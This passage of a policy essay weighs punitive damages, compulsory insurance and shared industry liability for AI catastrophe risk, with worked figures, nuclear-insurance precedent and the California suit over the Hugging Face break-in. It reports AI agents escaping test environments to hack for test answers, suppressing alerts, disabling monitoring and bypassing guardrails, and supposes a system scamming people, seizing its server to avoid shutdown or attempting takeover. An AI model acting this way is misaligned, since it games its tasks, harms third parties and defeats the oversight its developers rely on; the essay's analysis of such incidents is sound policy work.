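*BMW* raises a similar problem about geography, because it requires a state's punitive damages to serve that state's interest in protecting its own people and economy. If a California court counted only the state's about 39 million residents, a 1 in a million risk of extinction would make N $390 million rather than $80 billion. A claimant could answer that BMW's sales in other states were separate acts, many of them lawful where they took place, whereas releasing a dangerous AI in California is one act that endangers everyone.

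Weil told Filan about another obstacle. If punitive damages stand in for the compensation people could have claimed after a catastrophe, a strictly logical court might award nothing for the risk of a quick and painless extinction, since damages for a death mostly cover hospital bills, pain and the losses of surviving relatives. He thought a court that had accepted the rest of his argument would be very foolish to reach that result, but he would prefer a statute that settled the matter.

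### What a statute could fix

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process, and would require a major change throughout tort law. He also doubts that it would make developers more careful, because they would learn little about what to fix from an award based on a jury's estimate of a catastrophe that never happened. They may decide that good lawyers are a less risky investment than safety measures.

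Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that did not happen. But he argues that state courts have the power to award such damages and that doing so fits the deterrence rationale for punitive damages. On due process, he told Filan that a statute announcing the damages in advance might provide much of the notice the Supreme Court wants.

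A statutory formula is a good answer to part of the problem. In *BMW*, the Court objected partly because Alabama's maximum fine for deceptive trade practices was $2,000, which gave the company no warning of a $2 million penalty. A formula would give that warning, and the Supreme Court said that judges should defer substantially to legislatures on penalties. But notice would not obviously cure the objection in *Philip Morris*, which concerns whose harm a jury may punish. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty for near misses, payable to a public fund. The claimant would then receive ordinary compensation, and the penalty would not have to be justified by the harm to her.

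Weil told Filan that courts were "pretty unlikely" to make the change on their own, since it would require both state courts and the US Supreme Court to act. He noted that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are "much more prestigious people than I am". He still wants claimants to make the argument, because even one state's agreement would be valuable and a refusal could prompt legislation.

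A statute would also work sooner, because judges can't announce a rule until a case reaches them. If AI advances very quickly, the first award may come too late to affect anyone's decisions. But Weil admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue, and he said many state legislators he was talking to were afraid of opposing the technology companies. He thinks a statute would have better odds if politicians were seriously considering a ban or a pause, because making developers pay for the risk would then look like the moderate option. An event notice from Harvard College (2026) still lists punitive damages for uninsurable risks among the proposals he was to present there in February 2026, alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

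## Whether near misses will come and whether a court could price them

To make a developer pay for risking a catastrophe that hasn't happened, a court needs a lawsuit over a smaller accident, an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and a monetary value for the harm it would have caused. All three are hard to get when the catastrophe is extinction.

### Paying to prevent only the small accident

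Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for is $8 billion, or N. If the chance of a near miss is q and a court awards N after one, the developer expects to pay only q × N. If the court instead awards N / q, the developer expects to pay all of N.

Now suppose the developer can make small accidents rarer without making extinction any less likely. It might keep the system away from the kinds of customer who tend to sue, or patch the failures people have complained about and leave their cause alone. The table shows what it would gain, if the most it can lose is $1.75 trillion:

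| Chance of a near miss (q) | Expected payment if the award is N | Award if the court divides N by q | Expected payment if the court divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| 10% | $800 million | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $80 million | $800 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.1% | $8 million | $8 trillion | $1.75 billion |
| 0 | $0 | None | $0 |

The risk of extinction is the same in every row. If the court doesn't divide, reducing q from 10% to 1% saves the developer $720 million, so it would be willing to spend $500 million to do so. That spending would spare the victims of the small accidents but would not reduce the risk of extinction.

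If the court does divide, suppressing small accidents saves the developer nothing until the award exceeds W, the most the developer can lose. The developer expects to pay the smaller of N and q × W, so suppression starts to save it money once q falls below N/W. That threshold is about 1 in 220 here, and 40% for a developer that could lose only $20 billion.

The court also has to know what q was after the developer's efforts. If the developer has reduced q to 1% and the court still divides by 10%, the expected payment is $800 million again.

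### Weil's replies

The elasticity term in Weil's formula partly protects against this by giving more of the punitive damages to people whose injuries share a remedy with the catastrophe. AI agents might, for example, cheat on a test by breaking into the website that holds the answers. The developer could block that website, or it could find out why the agents cheat and train them not to. If blocking is the obvious remedy, preventing the accident does little to reduce the larger risk. The elasticity is low, so the court awards little in punitive damages for such accidents, and the developer gains little by blocking the website.

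This works if the system has several kinds of accident and the court can tell them apart. But the formula divides each elasticity by the average, so it moves N between claimants without changing the total. If every likely accident has a cheap superficial remedy, all the elasticities are low but their ratios to the average are still about 1, so the developer can still escape the whole charge with those remedies. A court could use the elasticity itself instead of the ratio, but that would remove most of the charge for the catastrophe along with the reward for suppression.

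Weil also told Filan that if a statute is already in force, near misses don't have to happen at all. Developers only have to expect that a dangerous system would probably have a near miss before it caused a catastrophe. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims never sue and juries vary. Weil agreed, "at the risk of seeming callous" about the people hurt.

The expectation of liability for near misses can deter developers even before one has happened, but it doesn't help with a developer that knows it has made near misses unlikely. Weil said he was worried about this and called it a Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

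Filan also worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that a system might be short-sighted and not mind getting caught once it had what it wanted, or it might try to take over and fail. He imagined one that scams people online to gather resources and perhaps seizes the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. He thought that even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one probably would.

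Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his mechanism won't reduce any uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Misuse may be an example, since a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen might hurt nobody until an attempt succeeds.

### Many incidents, few injuries

Small but worrying failures are common. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, in The Free Press Journal, reported that the models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from test environments and tried to evade monitoring. One Anthropic model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 15,000 attempts.

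This gives Weil some support, because today's systems do fail in small ways that resemble the feared large ones. But most of these incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. If a developer stops an escape inside its own laboratory, no outsider is injured and so no one can sue, which makes q much lower than the number of incidents suggests. It is also unclear how far the pattern will hold for more capable systems, which may be better at hiding what they do.

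### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test case so far is a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them got out of a closed test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

The harm was modest. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and reported no effect on other customers' content. The agents also reached some of the company's internal data, and the cleanup may have been expensive. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called the loss of data "fairly benign" but thought more sensitive targets were easy to imagine.

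Hugging Face was the obvious claimant. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* pointed out that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were missing, because OpenAI had identified itself, was solvent, and had publicly described its decision to weaken the models' safeguards for the test. Hugging Face would still have had to prove carelessness. It could have argued that weakening the safeguards was unreasonable, but Weil wasn't sure that it was, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing a less restricted model.

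If a human employee had done the same thing, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained him. The law doesn't treat AI agents as employees. Even if it did, employers are liable only for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. In Weil's comparison, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were like the first bouncer, because they were pursuing the high score they had been told to get, while an AI with an agenda of its own would be more like the second. So a rule that treated AI agents as employees would tend not to cover the most alarming near misses.

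Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI. Jacobs (2026) reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for security research. Nvidia later agreed to buy Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, then sued OpenAI, although it was not aware of any AI having hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

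The nonprofit sued on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, on the ground that it had diverted staff and resources to the incident. It wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The claimant with a real injury did not go to court, and the law the nonprofit sued under offers it no damages to which a judge could add Weil's punitive award.

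Weil's scheme might have changed Hugging Face's mind, since few companies would turn down a claim worth billions. It might also have discouraged OpenAI from coming forward. Hugging Face's own analysis of the break-in hadn't shown whose model was responsible, and OpenAI supplied the answer five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A developer that expected to pay billions for such a disclosure would have a strong reason to keep quiet. To prevent this, a legislature would have to make concealment cost more than disclosure, and make detection likely enough to deter developers from hiding their role.

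### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. He accuses the company of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but the complaint alleges that it admitted to investigators that there were more than 80.

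Detrow and Myrow (2026) report in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that foreseeability is one of the main questions in the case. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had found no other incident as severe. The first claim may help California, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

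The state is asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California courts have some freedom in deciding what counts as one violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, and if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, each would pay $44 million. Counting misleading statements to a large number of users could produce a much higher total. None of these methods would measure how much worse the incident could have been.

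So the case won't test Weil's scheme, though it could produce the facts needed for such a test. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, might give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. No court had ruled on the allegations by mid-November.

### Was it a near miss?

Even if California proves that the break-in was foreseeable, that won't prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable. To treat the incident as a near miss, a court would have to know what fault caused it, whether the same fault could have led to something far worse, and whether correcting the fault would have made the worse outcome less likely.

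Experts disagree about what was at fault. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment. If they are right, the remedy was better isolation, and the incident reveals little about the models. California alleges, however, that another agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI also reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These later episodes suggest that the problem goes beyond one badly built test environment.

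It is harder to judge whether the fault could have caused a catastrophe. "Perhaps the risk here was small," Weil wrote, because all the evidence showed the agents pursuing only the answers. He added that once OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and the agents had escaped, their narrow goals were the only barrier left. A court would want to know why the goals were narrow and whether OpenAI had good reason to rely on that. Evaluators could test the same models in a simulation where the answers were stored on a hospital's computers and see whether the models held back.

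Suppose Hugging Face had sued, won a few million dollars for its cleanup, and been the only likely claimant. If a near miss had been certain, so that the court didn't have to divide by q, the punitive damages would have been:

| Chance that the test would cause extinction | Punitive damages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | $8 million |
| 1 in 800 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million |
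| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |

Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power happens to match a risk of 1 in 800 million. Nothing that OpenAI, Hugging Face or California has published would let a jury determine which row is right. In his complaint, Bonta calls the risk of future harm "unknown" and blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for that.

### Estimating a risk after the event

Weil suggests using model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can and will do. As he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, evaluators would list the ways in which the system might cause an uninsurable catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and then the chance that it would do it if it were capable. With invented figures:

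| Pathway | Capable? | Would do it if capable? | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a terrorist release a pathogen | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Shuts down power grids | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | $5 trillion | $100 million |
| Takes control and kills everyone | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |

N is the sum of the last column, about $81 billion. Weil calls such a sum a lower bound because evaluators will have missed some pathways, but that is true only if they haven't overestimated the ones they list. Nearly all of N comes from the extinction row, where evaluators have the least evidence. Changing either probability in that row by a factor of ten changes N by almost as much.

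Testing can narrow down some of these figures. If a system behaves well in all of n independent runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. But this assumes that the tests resemble the real situation and that the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Evaluators also can't measure how often a system would try to take over the world by giving it real chances to do so. Weil proposes that they also look at general warning signs, such as deception, resistance to being shut down and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

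Weil would have jurors estimate the risk as of the time of the wrongful act, usually the training or deployment of the system. They would ask what a reasonable person would have thought the risk was, given what the developer knew or should have known then. The accident is evidence that the system was misaligned, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil thinks neither fact should change the estimate, though he told Filan that how a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known.

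For the Hugging Face break-in, the relevant moment would presumably be when OpenAI decided to run the test with weaker safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had already ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and a jury could consider those signs. Jurors would have to set aside what everyone learned afterwards, which is difficult when the break-in is the reason for the trial.

This rule about timing affects whether the court should divide by q. Imagine that one in ten systems of a certain kind has a fault, which always causes a near miss and brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. The others are harmless. When the developer releases one, it can't tell which kind it has, so the risk is 1 in a million and N is $80 billion. After a near miss, everyone knows that the system was faulty and that the risk was really 1 in 100,000, which gives $800 billion. Four courts might then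 reach these results:

| Estimate the court uses | Divides by q (10%)? | Award | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | No | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| At release | Yes | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| After the accident | No | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| After the accident | Yes | $8 trillion | $800 billion, if it could pay |

The two courts in the middle rows charge the right amount. A court that followed Weil's rule on timing but forgot to divide would charge a tenth of that amount, and one that made both adjustments would charge ten times that amount, but few jurors would see why either is wrong.

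### How far apart the experts are

Surveys suggest how much expert witnesses might disagree. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave about 0.4%. Both exercises predate the systems now in dispute, and opinions may have changed since.

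These figures also cover AI as a whole, but a court needs the risk from one system. Suppose a jury arbitrarily attributed a thousandth of the total risk to the defendant's system. A witness who put the total risk at 0.4% would then support an N of $320 billion, and one who put it at 10% would support $8 trillion.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and he thinks juries would fail to use all the available information. He adds that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find.

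Noisy awards can still deter, as Weil argues, but only if the developer can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose the correct award is $1.5 trillion, and juries are equally likely to award $300 billion or $2.7 trillion. The awards are right on average, but a developer that can lose at most $1.75 trillion pays an average of only about $1 trillion. When the correct award is near the limit of what a developer can lose, random error therefore lowers its average payment, just as a bias in its favour would.

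Trout's complaint that developers would learn little from such awards seems somewhat overstated. If a jury made OpenAI pay $80 billion for the Hugging Face break-in, other companies couldn't tell from the sum alone whether the jury had wanted better isolation, closer monitoring or no test at all. But to argue over elasticity, both sides' experts would have to explain in court which precautions reduce the larger risk. Trout is more convincing about the incentive to spend on lawyers. A developer that persuaded a jury that the risk was 1 in 10 million, rather than 1 in a million, would save $72 billion, and very few safety measures would save it that much.

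### A price for extinction

A court could reasonably value a life at more or less than $10 million. American agencies have raised their values over time, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was above $13 million. But these values reflect American incomes. The average income worldwide is about a sixth as high, so a court that adjusted for this might use about $2 million a life.

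Weil wants developers to take account of "all future civilization" as well. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year. At $10 million each, extinction would cost another $1 quadrillion for every year that humanity would otherwise have survived. Economists usually discount future losses, which means counting each year's loss as slightly smaller than the last. The total depends heavily on how they do it:

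| What the court counts | Cost of extinction | N for a 1 in a million risk | Largest risk that $1.75 trillion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at $2 million | $16 quadrillion | $16 billion | 1 in 9,100 |
| People now alive, at $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion | 1 in 46,000 |
| The same, plus future births discounted at 3% a year | $113 quadrillion | $113 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
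| The same, discounted at 1% a year | $180 quadrillion | $180 billion | 1 in 103,000 |
| The same, for a million years without discounting | $1 sextillion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 570 million |

A court would probably count only living people, while a legislature could choose any row of the table. But the higher the price the legislature sets, the smaller the risks a developer could pay for. Punitive damages are therefore less useful to someone who cares a great deal about future generations.

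N also depends on how large a harm a developer could compensate. Weil told Filan that courts should start by assuming a low limit on what is insurable, perhaps $10 billion. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, only harms above $100 billion would count towards N, because ordinary damages would cover the rest.

### Which risks a developer could pay for

A company with $1.75 trillion to lose could pay for an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 46,000, using the $80 quadrillion figure and assuming that a near miss is certain. If it isn't certain, the court has to divide by q, and the limit falls in proportion:

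| Most the company can lose | Near miss certain | 10% chance of a near miss | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 400 million |
| $300 billion | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 27 million |
| $1.75 trillion | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 460,000 | 1 in 4.6 million |

(The $1.75 trillion is what the owners could lose, not what claimants could collect.)

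Beyond these limits, a developer pays no more for building a more dangerous system. Reducing a risk of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would remove $72 trillion of expected harm, but the award after a near miss would bankrupt the company either way. The developer could still save money by making a near miss less likely, even if that did not make extinction less likely. So developers of the most dangerous systems would be the most tempted to suppress small accidents.

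A court would struggle to measure a risk small enough for a company to pay for. Even if a single test run could reproduce the whole danger, it would take about 140,000 runs without a failure to show that the risk was below 1 in 46,000, and far more to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million. A risk of 1 in 100 would be much easier to detect, but no company could pay for it.

A company could pay for a much higher chance of a smaller catastrophe. A million deaths would cost $10 trillion, so a company with $1.75 trillion to lose could pay for a 17.5% chance of them if a near miss were certain, or a 1.75% chance if the probability of a near miss were 10%. With only $20 billion to lose, those limits would be 0.2% and 0.02%. Courts are also more likely to have relevant evidence about such disasters, from past epidemics, industrial accidents and attacks on infrastructure.

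## Compulsory insurance and liability shared across the industry

If a legislature required AI developers to insure against the harm they might cause, developers would have to pay for the risk of a disaster while they still had the money. Premiums are due every year, even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas punitive damages are due only after an accident, when the developer may have too little money left to pay them.

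### What a premium does to care

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. Full insurance would cost $100 million a year, before adding the insurer's costs and profit. A manager who would ignore a distant 1% chance of ruin has to find that $100 million in this year's budget. Trout thinks turning the risk into a yearly expense is especially useful in AI, where the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks.

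Now suppose that $30 million of extra monitoring each year would halve the chance of the accident. It would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so the developer should buy it. Whether it does depends on how much it has to lose and how the insurer sets the premium:

| Developer's assets | Insurance | What the monitoring saves the developer | Does it buy the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | None | $50 million | Yes |
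| Over $10 billion | Full, at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Over $10 billion | Full, at a premium that follows the risk | $50 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | None | $5 million | No |
| $1 billion | Full, at a premium that follows the risk | $50 million | Yes |

The second row shows moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else will pay for the damage. The last row shows the argument for making insurance compulsory. As Shavell's model predicts, a developer with only $1 billion would not choose to buy this policy. If the law requires it to buy one, it has the same reason to pay for monitoring as a company that could cover the whole loss.

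This works only if the insurer can see the monitoring and lowers the premium because of it. If the insurer charges everyone the same, compulsory cover removes even the $5 million incentive the smaller developer had to be careful. A badly designed mandate can therefore make a company less careful than it would be with no mandate.

Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspect its premises, or refuse cover until it fixes a problem. Under a negligence rule, they can also save money by helping the customer avoid blame, which does not prevent accidents. Trout adds that courts often judge care by an industry's usual practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep that standard low. He favours strict liability partly because it leaves less to gain from arguing about fault.

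### How the United States insures nuclear power

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies were unwilling to build reactors while they faced unlimited liability. The Act makes the operator pay for all the harm a reactor accident does to the public, up to a limit, and requires the money to be arranged in advance. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences.

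The first layer is ordinary insurance. Each nuclear site must carry as much as insurers will sell, currently $500 million, and a single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all of it. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the coverage, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium based on the engineers' findings.

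The second layer comes from the whole industry. If damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge. They pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the two layers together at about $16.3 billion for one accident. Different accidents would divide up like this:

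| Damage to the public | From the site's insurance | From all operators | Cost per reactor | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| $16.3 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $0 |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $73.7 billion |

Victims might wait years for the second layer, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. Congress has promised only to consider further relief for any remaining damage, and the Act does not name a source of money for it. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar American disaster would be $47.8 billion.

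The government makes a firmer promise to operators of small reactors (under 100 megawatts of electrical output). These operators buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges for such cover according to the reactor's heat output. In the lowest band, up to $99 million of government cover costs $6 a year per thousand kilowatts, with a minimum of $100. A reactor with 250,000 kilowatts of heat output would pay $1,500 a year, which is a fair price only if the annual chance of a full payout is about 1 in 66,000. The fee gives operators no reason to take care, because it depends on the reactor's size and not on how well they run it.

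Contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites pay no damages. The government covers their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, and relies on fines and criminal penalties to keep them careful.

Insurers have paid victims promptly under this arrangement. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet exceeded the first layer of coverage. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because operators never face the full cost of the worst accidents.

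The second layer has a less obvious weakness. In the $10 billion accident, the operator at fault pays $100 million for its reactor, the same amount per reactor as every blameless operator. So most of its reason to take care has to come from elsewhere, such as the loss of a valuable reactor, the regulator's power to shut it down, and pressure from the rest of the industry.

Nuclear operators have faced this pressure in practice. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is owned by its customers and requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. But American reactors also operate under strict licences, so we cannot tell from their safety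 record how much the insurance contributed.

### Trout's plan for frontier developers

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes similar rules for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A developer's liability for such an event would be:

- strict
- exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not the businesses using its model
- limited to a fixed maximum
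- insured, by law

Exclusive liability, under which victims can sue only the developer, makes better use of scarce insurance. If victims could also sue a thousand of the developer's business customers over the same disaster, insurers would have to hold money against a thousand and one policies. But exclusive liability also removes some of those customers' reasons to take care, though the developer could restore them with contracts that require careless customers to reimburse it.

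Trout defends the limit by pointing out that insolvency limits liability anyway, so a limit well above what a developer could pay doesn't weaken its incentive to take care. That argument is sound for a start-up with $20 billion. Trout doubts that liability beyond $200 billion makes developers more careful, but for a company with $1.75 trillion to lose, a limit at that level would remove most of the incentive that the threat of a lawsuit adds.

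Under the proposal in his 2025 article, only the few most advanced developers would need insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, but each policy would have to cover about $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "captive", an insurer they own, because it would do little to restrain them.

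Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, about 30 to 45 times the rate for a nuclear site. He expects few would offer more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if developers did not form one. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, can borrow their engineers, and profits from safety research that no single member would pay for.

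A mutual of AI developers would be much smaller than the nuclear pool. If it had five members, each would pay 20% of a shared loss, compared with about 1% per reactor in a pool of 95. That would give every member a strong reason to watch the others, but it would spread the risk poorly. The members would also judge one another's safety while competing for the same customers, whereas electric utilities in different regions seldom compete.

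Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if more companies had to buy it. He was an independent researcher when he published the 2024 plan, and he says his employer did not fund the 2025 article. The developers, not his employer, would own the mutual he prefers.

### Making rivals pay the rest of the bill

Even with insurance, a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer and leave part of the damages unpaid. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the other frontier developers pay the rest. He bases this on state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay the claims owed by one that fails.

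This would give companies a financial interest in one another's safety. The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion to lose and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and it could halve that chance for $200 million. If it alone is liable, this reduces its expected loss by only $100 million, so it refuses. Under Friedman's rule, four equal rivals would owe the remaining $80 billion, or $20 billion each, so halving the chance would also reduce each rival's expected loss by $100 million. The five companies together would save $500 million, more than the $200 million cost.

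No single company saves enough to pay the $200 million alone, so companies would have to agree to split it. Friedman expects similar agreements on outside audits, minimum safety practices and shared tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. He would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals pay for them. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would owe nothing until the developer at fault had spent all it could, so its incentive to be careful would not change. In this respect his design is better than the nuclear pool, which charges careful and careless operators equally.

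He then weakens the rule by allowing exceptions, for example to save a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. Every developer facing bankruptcy would claim to be close to such a breakthrough. A fixed rule would be safer, even if it occasionally bankrupted a useful firm.

Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect a company's size, so a developer could reduce its share by training a smaller model but not by testing a large one more thoroughly. Large companies might also use safety agreements to keep out small competitors, and the exemption from competition law would make that easier.

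It is also unclear how closely rivals could watch one another. AI companies guard the details of their models, and a foreign developer might be out of reach of both the agreements and the courts. After a disaster, investors might sell shares in every AI company at once, so the rivals would have to raise the money when they could least afford it.

### A mutual backed by catastrophe bonds

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It proposes a mutual for frontier developers, with catastrophe bonds to bring in money from outside the industry. It also proposes strict liability for certain harms, suggests shared residual liability as a further layer, and would leave the largest losses to the government. Its 37 authors include Weil and employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but being listed does not mean that they endorse every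 claim.

With a catastrophe bond, investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes to pay claims. Suppose the mutual issues a $1 billion bond and pays investors 5% a year, or $50 million, on top of ordinary interest. If the disaster happens, the $1 billion is already in the trust, even if every AI company's shares have collapsed.

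This cover is expensive because the whole sum has to sit in the trust. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, which pays for hacking and data breaches. Daniel Reti and Weil have suggested that the bonds' price might still be informative, because investors would demand more interest if they began to think a developer's models were dangerous, and everyone could see the change. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because investors know much less than developers do and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

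A bond covering AI disasters would also have to define which events trigger a payout. An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that AI has no accepted equivalent. A bond that paid whenever a major model went offline might pay for a harmless outage but not for a pathogen the same model had helped design.

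### Can an insurer recognise a careful developer?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurance shows the limits of using insurers as regulators. According to Trout's account of their paper, cyber insurers set premiums largely by a company's size and industry because they struggle to measure its security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble and to fill their policies with exclusions.

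If they are right, two developers of the same size would pay the same premium, even if only one of them had spent $30 million on monitoring. Trout replies that insurers can require precautions without pricing them, as cyber insurers do when they require policyholders' staff to log in with a second proof of identity. He adds that a premium based on size still discourages companies from growing or releasing products too fast.

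The reply about size is convincing, but it describes something close to a tax on scale, which a government could collect without an insurer. Requiring precautions works only when somebody knows which ones to require. Two-factor authentication, for example, is a well-understood defence against a common attack, but there is no equivalent defence against an AI system that hides its intentions.

Cyber insurance has also made it harder to learn from failures. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that after a breach, companies and their insurers often suppress the investigators' findings to prevent their use as evidence of negligence. They recommend clearer liability for AI and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

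Trout finds that insurers price rare dangers fairly well when they have already thought about them, as with nuclear accidents, and badly when they have not. Before 11 September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it. Afterwards they withdrew the cover, which grounded airlines and stopped construction projects until the government stepped in. People have at least thought about AI catastrophes, but insurers have no past losses from which to estimate their frequency.

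### The public's share of the bill

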